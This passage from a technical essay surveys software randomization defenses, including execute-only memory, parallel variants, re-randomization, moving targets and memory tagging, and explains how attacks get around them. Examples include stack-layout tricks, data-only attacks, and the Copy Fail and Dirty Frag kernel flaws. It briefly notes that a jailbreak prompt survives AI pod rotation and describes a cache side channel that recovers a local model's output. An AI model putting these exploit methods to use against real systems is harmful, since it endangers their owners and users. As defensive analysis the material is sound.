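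Rudd and colleagues conclude that enforcing rules about where a program may jump is more worthwhile than randomizing more details. In *R2C*, Berlakovich and Brunthaler (2023) disagree. Brunthaler had worked on Readactor but not on the attack. Because the attack depends on knowing where the program stores its pointers, they randomize the data as well as the code, which slows programs by 6.6 to 8.5% on a newer version of the SPEC tests. Rudd and colleagues had already considered this approach and argued that an attacker who can read the data could, at least in theory, learn its layout too.

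Randomizing the data therefore works only if something interferes with the attacker's search. R2C does this with booby-trapped pointers, which are decoys meant to expose an attacker who uses them. They limit the number of tries, in addition to the larger random choice.

### Where execute-only memory is in use

Google made execute-only code the default for Android 10's system programs on 64-bit Arm processors. Android's *Execute-only memory (XOM) for AArch64 binaries* gives defense against just-in-time code reuse as the reason. Google dropped it in Android 11 because it interfered with another protection, Privileged Access Never (PAN).

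PAN stops the kernel from accidentally accessing an ordinary program's memory, because attackers try to trick the kernel into using data they control. *RFC-0159*, a design document for Fuchsia, another Google operating system, explains that PAN conflicts with execute-only memory because the processor applies PAN only to pages that ordinary programs can read. They can't read an execute-only page, so the processor treats it as a kernel page and lets the kernel access it. Linux dropped execute-only memory for the same reason. A developer replying in the mailing-list thread *How to disable Execute-only Memory globally with gradle and cmake?* (2020) called PAN "the more important mitigation".

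Newer Arm processors have a version of PAN that works with execute-only pages, and Murzin (2020), in *arm64*, proposed Linux changes to use it. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, went further in version 7.3, released in April 2023, by making programs execute-only by default on 64-bit Arm, 64-bit RISC-V and an older processor family.

Making code unreadable is harder on Intel-type machines. Programs there can use protection keys, a processor feature that controls access to groups of pages, but *Cabin* (2024) describes this protection as coarse and possible to bypass from an ordinary program. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Execute only memory*, a critical review of OpenBSD's defenses, says that OpenBSD's use of the keys conflicts with a protection in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which also needs them. The review also questions the threat, because nobody has seen Blind ROP used in a real attack.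 That is a fair reason to put other defenses first, though Bittau and colleagues showed that the attack works on real server software.

Execute-only memory is used in practice, but its availability depends on the processor and operating system. By itself it leaves code pointers readable, so it provides only part of Readactor's protection.

Page permissions also have gaps. Rudd and colleagues note that they restrict reads by the processor, but disks and network cards can transfer memory without checking them. An attacker may be able to change a setting so that an ordinary file operation copies code through such a transfer. Ten of the 16 servers and databases the researchers examined kept that setting in memory an attacker could alter. Linux also provides a file through which a process can read its own memory regardless of permissions, and many standard tools depend on the set of files that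 includes it.

### Two variants and one input

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a defense that works even if the attacker knows everything about it. The defender runs two or more variants of a program at once and sends each input to all of them. A monitor compares their behavior and stops them if it differs. The variants behave identically on legitimate input, but an attack that works on one should visibly fail on another.

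Suppose addresses run from 0 to 255, with variant P₀ using only 0 to 127 and P₁ using only 128 to 255. A function at address 45 in P₀ is at 45 + 128 = 173 in P₁. An attacker who wants the program to jump to this function has to put an address in the input, and both variants receive the same input. If the address is 45, P₀ runs the function but P₁ crashes because it has no memory there. An address of 173 has the opposite result. The monitor detects the crash in either case. It holds back replies and other outside effects until both variants request the same one, so the variant that ran the function can't affect anything outside.

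On a real machine, the highest bit of the address separates the two ranges. Cox and colleagues define two properties that the variants must have. Let S be the state of the original program and Sᵥ the matching state of variant v. Let T and Tᵥ be the functions that give the next state after input p, and let Cᵥ translate a variant's state back into the original's. C₀ changes nothing, and C₁ flips the highest bit of every address. Normal equivalence requires that for every legitimate input,

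Cᵥ(Tᵥ(Sᵥ, p)) = T(S, p).

The second property, detection, requires any input that compromises one variant to put another into a state that the monitor recognizes as an alarm. An attack that fails in the other variant without causing such a state would go unnoticed.

If the system ran just one of the two layouts, chosen at random, an attacker would guess wrong at most once. When both run in parallel, an exploit for either one fails every time. Two address ranges are enough because the defense doesn't depend on keeping the layouts secret. Many leaks also raise an alarm because the two outputs differ. If a bug sends out a pointer, P₀ sends 45 and P₁ sends 173.

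This guarantee covers only attacks that need an absolute address. An overflow that changes a neighboring variable has the same effect in both variants, so the monitor detects no difference. The monitor would also miss an attack that changes only the lower part of an existing address and leaves the highest bit alone. An address-oblivious reuse attack would have trouble reading a pointer out of the system, but if the attacker could make each variant copy one of its own pointers, both would call the same function.

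Each additional class of attack therefore needs its own variation. For injected code, Cox and colleagues give each variant its own marker byte, put it before every instruction, and check the markers before execution. The markers aren't secret, but injected code can carry only one of them in any one place. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, a later paper by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues in the same research group, extends the method to some attacks that corrupt data.

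#### What two copies cost

Cox and colleagues ran the Apache web server on a single machine under light and full load. The last two columns show systems with two variants.

| Measurement | Ordinary Apache | Separate address ranges | Different instruction markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, light load | 2.35 ms | 2.77 ms | 3.02 ms |
| Response time, full load | 17.65 ms | 34.20 ms | 48.30 ms |
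| Data served, full load | 9.70 MB/s | 5.06 MB/s | 3.55 MB/s |

The machine does every computation twice but reads each file and sends each reply only once. A lightly loaded web server spends much of its time waiting for disks and the network, so running a second variant with separate addresses adds only about 18% to the response time. When the processor is always busy, the server can handle only about half as much work. Extra processors can reduce the slowdown if they would otherwise be idle, but they still cost money.

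### Alarms without attacks

The monitor treats any divergence between variants as an attack, but two copies of a program can differ for harmless reasons. Cox and colleagues first ran each variant on its own computer, so if a web page included the time or the server's network address, the two replies could differ and set off a false alarm.

Their second version ran both variants on one machine and put the monitor in the Linux kernel. When a variant asks the kernel for something, such as the time or the contents of a file, the monitor waits for the other variant to make the same request. It then carries out the request once and gives both the same answer. This removes most harmless differences, but two important sources remain:

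- Threads: a program with several threads may run them in a different order in each variant. Two threads might write to a log in the order A, B in one variant and B, A in the other.
- Signals: the kernel can interrupt a program to notify it of an event. Both variants receive the notification, but one may have got slightly further in its work and respond differently.

A program whose output depends on its addresses, as with the Apple dictionaries described earlier, can also cause false alarms.

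Ignoring small differences between the variants would reduce false alarms but give attackers an opening. An attacker who can use a harmless difference to put the variants in different states may then send an input that reaches the flaw in only one of them, while the other processes it normally and raises no alarm. Cox and colleagues suggest instead making the kernel run the threads in the same order in both variants.

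The system also has to restrict what a protected program can do. It blocks requests to launch another program and limits memory sharing, because either could let a variant escape the monitor. Apache still ran under these restrictions, but other servers might not. After an alarm, the monitor restarts the variants, which is simple if they store nothing between requests and difficult otherwise. Attackers can therefore still interrupt the service, but they learn nothing that helps them control it.

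### When protections undo each other

DARPA later funded work on parallel variants through its Cyber Fault-tolerant Attack Recovery (CFAR) program. The research company Galois led one of the teams. According to Galois' *Protecting Applications with Automated Software Diversity*, the team aimed to protect old C and C++ programs without finding and fixing every bug.

Giving each variant more random differences can make the set less secure. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2016) shows that techniques that are each safe when used alone in a variant set can be vulnerable when combined.

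Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* gives an example with shuffled functions and stack variables. Suppose an attacker wants to call a function at address 12,345 in variant 1 and 67,890 in variant 2. The attacker's input overflows a 16-byte buffer on a stack that also holds an 8-byte variable. If the variable comes between the buffer and the return address in both variants, the return address is 24 bytes from the start of the buffer in both. The attacker can put only one number there, so at least one variant jumps to the wrong place and the monitor detects it.

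Suppose the compiler also shuffles the stack and puts the variable before the buffer in variant 2. The return address there is then only 16 bytes from the start of the buffer. The attacker can write 67,890 at position 16 and 12,345 at position 24. Variant 1 reads its return address from position 24 and variant 2 reads it from position 16, so both jump to the same function and the monitor detects no difference.

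| Distance from start of buffer | Attacker writes | What is there in variant 1 | What is there in variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 67,890 | The 8-byte variable | The return address |
| 24 bytes | 12,345 | The return address | Data beyond the return address |

Shuffling the stack is useful on its own because it stops an overflow from reaching the same variable in both variants. But here it gives the attacker a separate place in the same input for each variant. An attacker who doesn't know the two layouts would have to guess them, so the combination again depends on secrecy, which parallel variants were supposed to make unnecessary.

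Galois also explains why it is wrong to use the common estimate of P^N for an attack's probability of success against N randomized variants, where P is its probability of success against one. This estimate, which would be 1/10,000 for two variants with P = 1/100, is valid only if success against one variant is independent of success against the other. A single input designed for both variants breaks that assumption.

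Parallel variants can also miss an attack when they are combined with SafeStack, a protection in the clang compiler. SafeStack moves vulnerable buffers onto a separate stack, away from return addresses. This protects the return addresses, but they no longer sit between one function's buffer and another function's data. An overflow can then reach the data without damaging a return address, so the variants may never diverge.

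Even a single technique can leave a gap. A program might store its data in encoded form, with a different secret key in each of two variants. If an attacker overwrites the variable that records whether a user is an administrator, the result decodes to a different random number in each variant. But if the program treats any nonzero number as "yes", both variants almost certainly grant access. Galois solved this by having the monitor compare the exact values used in such decisions.

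Cox and colleagues had warned in 2006 that combining defenses requires more variants. For each class of attack, they wanted two variants that differ only in the detail that stops it, so n such details require n + 1 variants. To combine separate address ranges with instruction markers, for example, a defender could run an original, a second variant with different addresses and a third with different markers, which means doing the computation three times.

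Galois recommends a similar arrangement, in which two "twin" variants store their data in the same relative positions but have different code layouts and data keys. No address is valid in every variant. A third variant can store its data in reverse order to catch overflows that run in only one direction.

### Parallel variants outside security research

Parallel variants do not appear to have become a common defense for ordinary software. The extra computation alone puts them far above the 5 to 10% slowdown that Larsen and colleagues considered acceptable, and threads remain hard to synchronize. Polinsky, Martin and colleagues tried to make the computing overhead more manageable in *n-m-Variant Systems*, a design for cloud web applications that lets administrators trade security against computing resources.

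Researchers have also recently used variants to find faults that no attacker put in the software. In *Galapagos* (2024), language models write alternative versions of a function, and the program compares their results as it runs. In one test it reports, a compiler bug made a function silently return a wrong value. Ten alternative versions did not trigger the bug, so the results disagreed and the program stopped. Having several teams write the same program is an old idea, but it is expensive. Cox and colleagues also cite experiments in which separate teams made the same mistakes. Language models make this cheaper, though versions from a single model might also share mistakes.

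*Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) uses separate address ranges to detect physical faults. A voltage or electromagnetic disturbance can change the address of a processor's next instruction. If the same change affects identical copies of a program, they all jump to the same wrong instruction, and comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. DME gives each copy its own address range, so the same change sends the copies to different parts of the program and a comparison reveals the fault. The paper claims guaranteed detection only for changes above a minimum size.

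## Changing the random choice on a schedule

ASLR usually picks addresses when a program starts, and a server program may run for months, so an attacker can use a leaked address days after reading it. Re-randomization changes the addresses while the program runs, so leaked ones stop working. This adds at most one bit of security against blind guessing, but it forces an attacker who knew an address to go back to guessing.

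### How long a leaked value lasts

Suppose the defender draws a new value every T seconds, and an attacker needs t seconds to turn a leaked value into a finished attack. That includes receiving the leak, building the exploit, sending it and waiting for it to take effect. If the leak comes u seconds after a redraw, the value has T − u seconds left, so the attack works only if

t < T − u.

An attacker who can't tell when the redraws happen is equally likely to start at any point in the period. An attack that takes time t then succeeds with probability 1 − t/T if t is less than the period T, and zero otherwise. With a 60-second period, a 45-second attack succeeds a quarter of the time.

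But an attacker who can repeat the leak can also learn the schedule. The attacker reads the same pointer repeatedly, and when its value changes, the defender has just redrawn. If the attack starts at that moment, u is almost zero, so the 45-second attack succeeds every time.

| Period T | Attack time t | Success at a random moment | Success just after a redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 45 s | 25% | 100% |
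| 60 s | 1 s | 98% | 100% |
| 1 s | 0.1 s | 90% | 100% |
| 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 0% | 0% |

The defender can remove this advantage by redrawing at irregular times. If a redraw is equally likely at every moment and comes every T seconds on average, a leaked value stays valid for at least t seconds with probability e^(−t/T), no matter when the attacker reads it. With T = 60, the 45-second attack succeeds 47% of the time. But an attack that takes 60 seconds succeeds 37% of the time, whereas a strict 60-second schedule would always stop it. A strict schedule is therefore safer if the defender can make its period shorter than the fastest attack.

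### Redrawing between output and input

An early system for the Minix 3 operating system could redraw its random choices as often as once a second. Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues point out in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (2015) that a second is long enough for a remote attacker to read memory and send back an exploit. Redrawing on a fixed schedule also wastes computation when nobody is communicating with the program.

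Their own system, TASR, ties the redraws to communication. A remote attacker learns nothing until the program sends something out, and can't use what they learned until the program reads something in. TASR redraws between the two:

1. When the program produces output, such as a reply over the network, the kernel sets a flag.
2. When the program next asks for input, the kernel checks the flag. If it is set, the kernel pauses the program before delivering the input.
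3. The kernel picks new random addresses for the program's code. A temporary helper corrects every pointer to the code, and the kernel then moves the code and clears the flag.
4. The program resumes and reads the input.

For example, a reply might reveal that a function is at address 5,000. However quickly the attacker responds, the function will have moved to 8,200 by the time the program reads the next message, and a jump to 5,000 will probably crash the program. TASR also picks new addresses when a server creates a child process, so an attacker can't learn an address byte by byte from a series of identical children.

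The helper has to find every code pointer. If it misses one, the program will probably crash, and if it mistakes an ordinary number for a pointer, it will corrupt the program's data. Bigelow and colleagues therefore modified the gcc compiler to record where each code pointer is at every instruction. They could not do the same for data pointers, because C lets programmers store a data address in an ordinary integer and do arithmetic with it, so TASR leaves the data where it is.

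This gives an attacker something stable to use. Suppose the program keeps a function pointer at address 700. The attacker can't predict the function's address but may be able to make the program read the pointer at 700 and call the function it points to. Bigelow and colleagues consider this attack much weaker than ordinary code reuse, since the attacker can call only functions that already have pointers and can't easily chain gadgets. The attack resembles the address-oblivious attack on Readactor, which also used pointers without learning where they led.

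TASR doesn't protect a browser from a malicious script either. The script runs inside the browser's process, so it can leak an address and use it without any output passing through the kernel. The researchers suggest redrawing the memory layout whenever control passes from the script to the browser's code, but they didn't build this.

On 11 programs from SPEC CPU 2006, TASR caused an average slowdown of 2.1% and a maximum of 10.1%. These programs mostly calculate and rarely communicate. Eight of them triggered six or fewer redraws per run, and the one with the 10.1% slowdown triggered two. The measured slowdown therefore comes mainly from keeping track of pointers. A web server would redraw for almost every request, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that SPEC doesn't capture the full slowdown for such a program.

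### Redrawing continuously

*Shuffler* (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) returned to randomizing on a timer, but at much shorter intervals. It typically rearranges a program's functions every 20 to 50 milliseconds. It works on a compiled program and needs no changes to the kernel, as long as the compiler and linker have kept some extra information about where the code pointers are.

Correcting every code pointer 20 times a second would be slow, so Shuffler replaces each one with the number of an entry in a hidden table. If a function's number is 32, the program's data keeps that number when the function moves, and only entry 32 in the table changes. Return addresses are too common for this method, so the program XORs them with a secret key instead. After a shuffle, each thread updates the return addresses on its own stack.

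Preparing a new copy of the code takes about 15 milliseconds. If the program had to wait for this in every 20-millisecond period, it would have only five milliseconds left to run. Shuffler instead prepares the copy in a separate thread while the program keeps running the old copy, so the program stops for only about 0.06 milliseconds to switch. Preparing the copy still uses processor time.

Williams-King and colleagues reported that Shuffler slowed SPEC CPU by 14.9% when it shuffled every 50 milliseconds. In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020) independently measured Shuffler on eight applications, including web servers and Firefox. The average slowdown was 3% with a shuffle every second, 5% with one every 100 milliseconds and 12% with one every 10 milliseconds.

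Shuffler cannot pause the program if a shuffle takes too long. The time between shuffles can therefore grow on a busy machine, and an attacker who can overload the server might gain extra time. The numbers that replace code pointers may be another weakness because they stay valid after every shuffle. An attacker might copy one over another, as an attack published a year after Shuffler did with Readactor's disguised pointers.

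### How fast can an attacker be?

The developers of TASR and Shuffler tested their working prototypes against existing attacks. Bigelow and colleagues used Braille, a tool that automates Blind ROP, against a version of nginx with a real overflow. TASR defeated Braille in the first of its six stages. Braille pieced together a return address over several requests, but the code moved between requests, so the finished address matched no running process. Braille then searched endlessly from that address for a useful gadget.

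Braille was built for servers that keep the same layout after a crash. The researchers did not adapt it to redraws, and an attacker who knew about TASR would probably have targeted the data that stays in place. The test is good evidence that TASR stops byte-by-byte searches for code addresses, but it doesn't show how well TASR would work against an adaptive attacker.

Williams-King and colleagues compared Shuffler's period with published times for just-in-time code reuse attacks, which range from 2.3 to 378 seconds. Even the fastest takes 46 times as long as a 50-millisecond period. But the people who wrote those attacks had little reason to make them faster, because the layout never changed while the attacks ran. The researchers also say Shuffler stops Blind ROP, though Columbia University's *New Software Continuously Scrambles Code to Foil Cyber Attacks* reports that they still wanted to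 improve its defense against exploits that use server crashes.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the deadline more systematically. They timed how long just-in-time code reuse took to collect a useful set of gadgets, starting from one leaked code pointer. The shortest times were between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the application. They did not launch complete exploits, because an exploit for one program rarely works on another, and a failed exploit doesn't prove that the program is secure.

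Redrawing just inside that limit is risky because some starting points are much faster than others. In nginx, 3 of 111 leaked pointers led to a complete set of gadgets in much less time than average, and an adaptive attacker could look for those. The search also included rare gadgets for making system calls, and attacks that don't need them could finish sooner. A period of one second therefore leaves little margin, while a period of 50 milliseconds is 30 times shorter than the limit. The researchers add that their limit applies only to just-in-time code reuse, not to side channels.

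Much of Shuffler's protection depends on meeting the deadline. Ahmed and colleagues found that one shuffle of nginx reduced the number of gadgets without side effects by only 24%, and the number in a broader group by 3%. An attacker who finds the remaining gadgets in time can still use them.

### Which attacks redrawing can stop

In 2011, Evans and colleagues identified the kinds of attack that redrawing the random choice could affect. They assumed an attacker who already knew of a flaw in the program and needed only to learn the random choice.

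| Attack | How it deals with the random choice | Benefit of redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses only details that the defense leaves unrandomized | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program to apply the secret for the attacker | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses, sometimes with an exploit that fits many values | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Learns the secret from the program, then attacks | Possible, but only with very frequent redraws |
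| Incremental | Collects the secret in pieces | Potentially large |

Software can build an exploit from leaked data automatically, so Evans and colleagues estimate that a probing attack needs only about two network round trips between leaking the data and using it. They thought redrawing the random choice that often would add too much overhead for most services. TASR and Shuffler are attempts to make it practical.

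For incremental attacks, they calculated how often the defender has to redraw. Take a four-byte key that the attacker finds one byte at a time, with up to 256 tries for each byte. If the defender changes the key after every m tries, the attacker has to find all four bytes within those m tries or start again. For m up to 256, the chance of doing so is

P(m) = C(m, 4)/256⁴,

where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the m tries to be the correct ones. The average number of tries is then about m/P(m). The last column below uses the speed of the Apache attack, about 150 tries a second.

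| New key after | Chance of success per key | Average tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain | 514 | 3 seconds |
| 100 tries | 1 in 1,100 | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| 50 tries | 1 in 18,600 | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 tries | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| 4 tries | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Evans and colleagues say that redrawing the random choice every 50 or 100 tries is ineffective, because the attacker's overall chance of success soon passes 90%. They also cite a system that changed instruction-set keys every 100 milliseconds with an average overhead of 14%. At 150 tries a second, each key would last for 15 tries. The average attack would then take about three and a half days instead of three seconds, which is a large improvement if somebody notices the crashes.

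The defender can also make a new random choice after particular events, such as a crash or the opening of a file. An attacker may then look for a way to probe the program without triggering the event, as a script can with TASR. Evans and colleagues therefore recommend making new choices at timed intervals as well as after events.

They also suggest combining two kinds of randomization and staggering the redraws. If an attack needs two secrets at once, and the defender changes each one every T seconds, with the two changes staggered by T/2, the pair never stays the same for longer than T/2 seconds. This helps only if the attacker can't test the secrets separately.

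Redrawing the random choice makes some attacks easier. Horn's kernel exploit is an example, because it waited until the stack was in a suitable place. Evans and colleagues list no attack of this kind.

### Moving networks and platforms

Defenders can also change a machine's network address or operating system, or move a program to another machine. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) cites work on moving containers (packages that hold a program and the files it needs) between machines, and on changing the locations of intrusion detectors in a cloud network.

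Changing a server's network address does little against an attacker who scans every possible address, because scanning is blind guessing. It helps more against an attacker using last week's list of addresses. It doesn't help if the attacker can look up the current address the way customers do, so it suits private services better than public websites.

Rotating operating systems can make a break-in more likely. If a service runs on four systems in turn for an hour each, an attacker with an exploit for only one of them waits at most three hours. If the defender had picked one system at random and kept it, the attacker would have had a one-in-four chance of getting in. Rotation helps after the break-in, when the next switch removes the intruder. An hour may be too short to copy a large database, but it is long enough to steal a password.

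Several works the survey cites model the defense as a mathematical game between attacker and defender. Researchers can use such a model to find a good plan for switching between configurations, but they have to decide in advance what the attacker can do. The model can't show what happens when a real attacker finds an option they left out.

### Rotating AI services

*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies moving target defense to the servers that run AI models. Many companies manage such servers with Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in small groups of containers called pods. ADA continually replaces these pods with new ones. When it replaces a pod that an intruder has taken over, the intruder loses the pod and any malicious software that exists only there.

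One of ADA's authors works for R6 Security, which promotes a similar product. The company's post, *AI Inference Is Static. Attackers Know It*, describes the approach as "We rotate the environment, not the model." The main limitation is that the replacement pod runs the same model, so any text that made the model disobey its operator before will work again. Each new pod also has the same flaws in its server software, unless somebody has fixed them. ADA should therefore be tested against an attacker who automatically repeats the break-in after each rotation. Rotation protects the service only if repeating the attack takes a large part of each pod's life.

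It also matters which detail the defender re-randomizes, as a recent attack on locally run language models shows. A model produces numbers called tokens, and ordinary software looks up each token's text in a table in memory. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can reconstruct the text by observing which parts of the processor's cache these lookups use. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same processor core. The attacker uses that program to send prompts to the model, learns which cache patterns go with which text, and then decodes what the model writes for someone else.

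One widely used tokenizer library can give the table a different random layout each time the software starts, but the layout then stays fixed. Local model servers often run for a long time because reloading a model is slow, so the attacker can learn the patterns once and keep using them. Changing the ASLR offsets shouldn't help, because ASLR moves memory by whole pages, while the cache patterns in this attack depend on positions within a page. The defender would have to rearrange the table itself.

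Even then, the attacker could learn the new patterns by sending more prompts. They could also save cache recordings of the victim's text and decode them later, as long as they learned the patterns while the same layout was in use. Unlike a leaked code address, a recording of private text stays useful after a redraw. To protect the text, the defender would have to rearrange the table before the attacker could learn each layout.

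## Attacks that do not need the secret

Re-randomizing a system hinders only attackers who need to know the current random choice. Increasing the number of possible layouts does not stop an exploit that works against all of them.

Many real attacks are like this. Some change a program's data without redirecting its code, and others use errors in the program's logic.

### Changing the data and leaving the code alone

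Suppose a program stores each user's record in one block of memory, with 16 bytes for the name followed by one byte that is 1 for administrators and 0 for everyone else. The block starts at a random address B, so the administrator byte is at B + 16. If the program doesn't check the length of the name, a 17-byte name whose last byte is 1 turns an ordinary user into an administrator. With 29 bits of randomness, B has 537 million possible values, and the same input works for all of them.

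*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a data-only attack in which an overflow changes a variable that records whether the user has logged in. The program's own code runs in its normal order, so the attacker needs neither injected code nor gadgets. Randomizing the order of the fields in each record could stop the attack, but Evans and colleagues say that no tool can do this safely in general without a deeper analysis of the program.

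In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) attacked widely used web, file-transfer and remote-login servers through known memory errors, changing only the programs' data. They changed settings, user identities, input that the program had already checked, and the results of login decisions. Each attack did as much damage as one that hijacked the code through the same error. Security researchers had previously believed that such data-only attacks were rare in real software.

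One target, the file server WU-FTPD, briefly took on administrator rights for a certain operation, then gave them up by switching back to the user number stored in memory. The researchers logged in as an ordinary user and changed the stored number to 0, the administrator's number. The server then switched to user 0 and kept its administrator rights, so the researchers could download the password file, add an entry and upload it again.

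Chen and colleagues suspected that attackers seldom did this because hijacking code was easier and required less knowledge of the particular program. They predicted that attackers would learn to do it once defenses made hijacking code harder.

Some data-only attacks do need an address. In the WU-FTPD attack, the researchers had to specify where in memory the user number was, so ASLR would have made the attack harder. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) describes FlowStitch, which builds data-only attacks automatically. All its attacks got past non-executable memory, but only just over half also got past ASLR.

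Data-only attacks can also do more than change a single value. In data-oriented programming, the attacker looks for a loop in the program that contains useful operations, such as adding or copying numbers. The attacker then corrupts the data before each pass to choose which operation takes effect and on what values. Chong notes that such attacks can in principle carry out any computation, even though the program never leaves its legitimate paths.

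### Copy Fail

An attacker exploiting a logic error may not need to know anything about memory, because the program itself finds the right location before making the mistake there. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes such an error in the Linux kernel. The vulnerability, also called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in an area of memory called the page cache and runs programs from those copies. The Copy Fail vulnerability let users change the cached copy of a file that they could read but had no permission to change, four bytes at a time. If the file was a program that always runs with administrator rights, the altered copy ran with those rights too.

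Im traces the flaw to changes that developers made over six years:

- In 2011, Linux gained an encryption routine that used its caller's output area as scratch space. Only the kernel called it, so this did no harm.
- In 2015, Linux let ordinary programs send data to such routines, including pages from the page cache. That year's version of the routine also wrote four bytes past the end of its proper output, but the cached pages were only in the input, which was separate.
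- In 2017, an optimization made the input and output share memory. The four extra bytes could now land in a cached file.

Each change was reasonable by itself, and nobody noticed the combination for nearly nine years. Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also traces the flaw to the 2017 optimization.

KASLR doesn't help because the attacker specifies a file and a position within it, and the kernel works out where that is in memory. According to Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, a summary page from the team that found the flaw, most Linux exploits of this type need precise timing or a kernel-specific offset. The Copy Fail exploit needed neither, and the team ran one unmodified 732-byte script on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE, with kernels from three release lines, and gained administrator rights on all four. They claim it works on essentially every distribution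 since 2017, which is plausible because the flawed code was in the shared kernel, but they tested only those four.

Using more random bits or redrawing them more often would have made no difference, nor would running two variants of a program in parallel on the same Linux kernel. A different kernel, such as FreeBSD's, would have stopped the script because it doesn't contain the faulty code, but a defender has only a few kernels to choose from.

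Developers fixed Copy Fail by removing the 2017 optimization, which they concluded had no benefit. The main Linux kernel had the fix nine days after the finders reported the flaw. A researcher had suspected that cached files could reach the encryption code, and an automated AI scan guided by that hint found the flaw in about an hour.

### Dirty Frag

A related attack, Dirty Frag, became public about a week after Copy Fail. The Hacker News reports that Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered it, combined two other logic errors that also let a user alter cached files. One requires a permission that Ubuntu blocks, and the other requires a networking module that Ubuntu loads by default but most distributions leave out. An attacker with both can therefore take over most Linux distributions.

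Dirty Frag doesn't need a KASLR leak, as trackr.live's *Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500)* points out. Kim adds that the kernel doesn't crash when the exploit fails. A crash monitor would therefore miss failed attempts.

Dirty Frag also shows the limits of repairing one flaw at a time. Administrators who had disabled the module affected by Copy Fail were still vulnerable to Dirty Frag. James (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, then relayed the disclosure of Fragnesia, another bug in the same part of the kernel that needed its own patch. Disabling the modules involved in Dirty Frag did stop Fragnesia, so turning off unneeded features protected against more than the Dirty Frag patch did.

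A fix can even help attackers. SiCk (2026) reports in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* building an exploit from the publicly posted fix, before the date Kim had planned to disclose the flaw. Compiler diversification can hide a fix in a released program file, but not in public source code.

### List the attacks before counting the bits

A defender can find out in advance where randomization will fail:

1. List the classes of attack that the system faces, including those that don't involve a memory error.
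2. For each class, write down what the attacker has to know and check whether the defense randomizes it. Where possible, run a sample attack under several random choices. If the same input works every time, the attack doesn't depend on the choice.
3. Treat every remaining class as undefended until some other measure covers it.

The table applies this to ASLR.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | Does ASLR help? |
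|---|---|---|
| Code reuse | The address of existing code | Yes, unless the address leaks |
| Changing a value at a chosen address | The address of the value | Yes, unless the address leaks |
| Overflowing into the next field of a record | The distance between the fields | No |
| Inserting commands into a database query | How the website builds its queries | No |
| Copy Fail | A file and a position in it | No |

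Suppose a share f of the attacks need no address and always work, while the rest have to guess N random bits. The chance that a randomly chosen attack succeeds on its first try is

P = f + (1 − f)/2^N.

If f is 5%, then P is 5.0014% with 16 bits and 5.0000002% with 29. The 13 extra bits make code reuse 8,192 times harder but barely change P. If an attack that needs no address is available, an adaptive attacker will use it instead of choosing at random, and will succeed every time.

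The same check applies to trained models, since one altered image can fool many different classifiers.

### Removing the flaw

The alternatives to randomizing are to remove the programming error or to check for its effects.

A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside the data it is supposed to use. In such a language, the 17-byte name would cause an error instead of creating an administrator. The protection doesn't depend on a secret, so it holds even if the attacker knows every address. Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks* gives as examples Swift, which Apple introduced in 2014, and Rust, which Android has used since 2021.

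Switching to a memory-safe language requires somebody to rewrite the old code. Compilers can add similar checks to existing C programs, but Chong cites one such system that made programs take 116% longer on average. Even a memory-safe language might not have prevented Copy Fail, because the kernel had passed the cached pages to the encryption routine as writable memory.

Control-flow integrity takes less computation because it checks only where the program jumps. Before following a pointer to code, the program checks that the destination is permitted, which "limits control flow to well-known locations" (*Block Oriented Programming*). An attacker who has read every address in the program still can't jump into the middle of a function to use a gadget there. But the attacker can change data freely, so these checks don't stop the 17-byte name.

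### Memory tagging

Memory tagging combines a check with a random choice. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published its version in 2019. When a program requests a block of memory, the memory allocator gives the block a small random number called a tag. The pointer to the block carries the same tag in spare bits of the address. Each time the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags and allows the access only if they match.

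Suppose a block of memory has tag 3 and the next block has tag 9. A pointer with tag 3 works anywhere in the first block, but if a write overflows into the second, the processor stops it because the tags differ. Tagging also catches the use of memory that a program has freed. When the allocator reuses the first block, it might change the tag to 12, and an old pointer with tag 3 no longer works.

#### Guessing a four-bit tag

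Arm's tags have four bits, so an attacker who has to guess one succeeds with probability 1/16. If the guess is wrong, the program crashes and the system logs the event.

If the program restarts with new tags after each crash, the chance of at least one success in t tries is

1 − (15/16)^t.

The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 11th try, and the attacker needs 16 tries on average. An attack that needs three independent tags at once succeeds one time in 4,096.

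Four bits would be useless for ASLR, because 16 tries take about a tenth of a second at the speed of the Apache attack. Memory tags can be this short because the allocator deliberately gives neighboring blocks different tags, so a simple overflow from one block into the next always fails. Knowing the tags doesn't help unless the attacker can also change the tag in the pointer. The odds of 1 in 16 apply to attackers who can forge a pointer or find an old one whose tag might match.

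As with ASLR, a server that restarts automatically gives the attacker more guesses. A spy attacking one person's phone risks more by guessing, because repeated crashes could expose an exploit that cost millions of dollars to develop.

#### Apple's version

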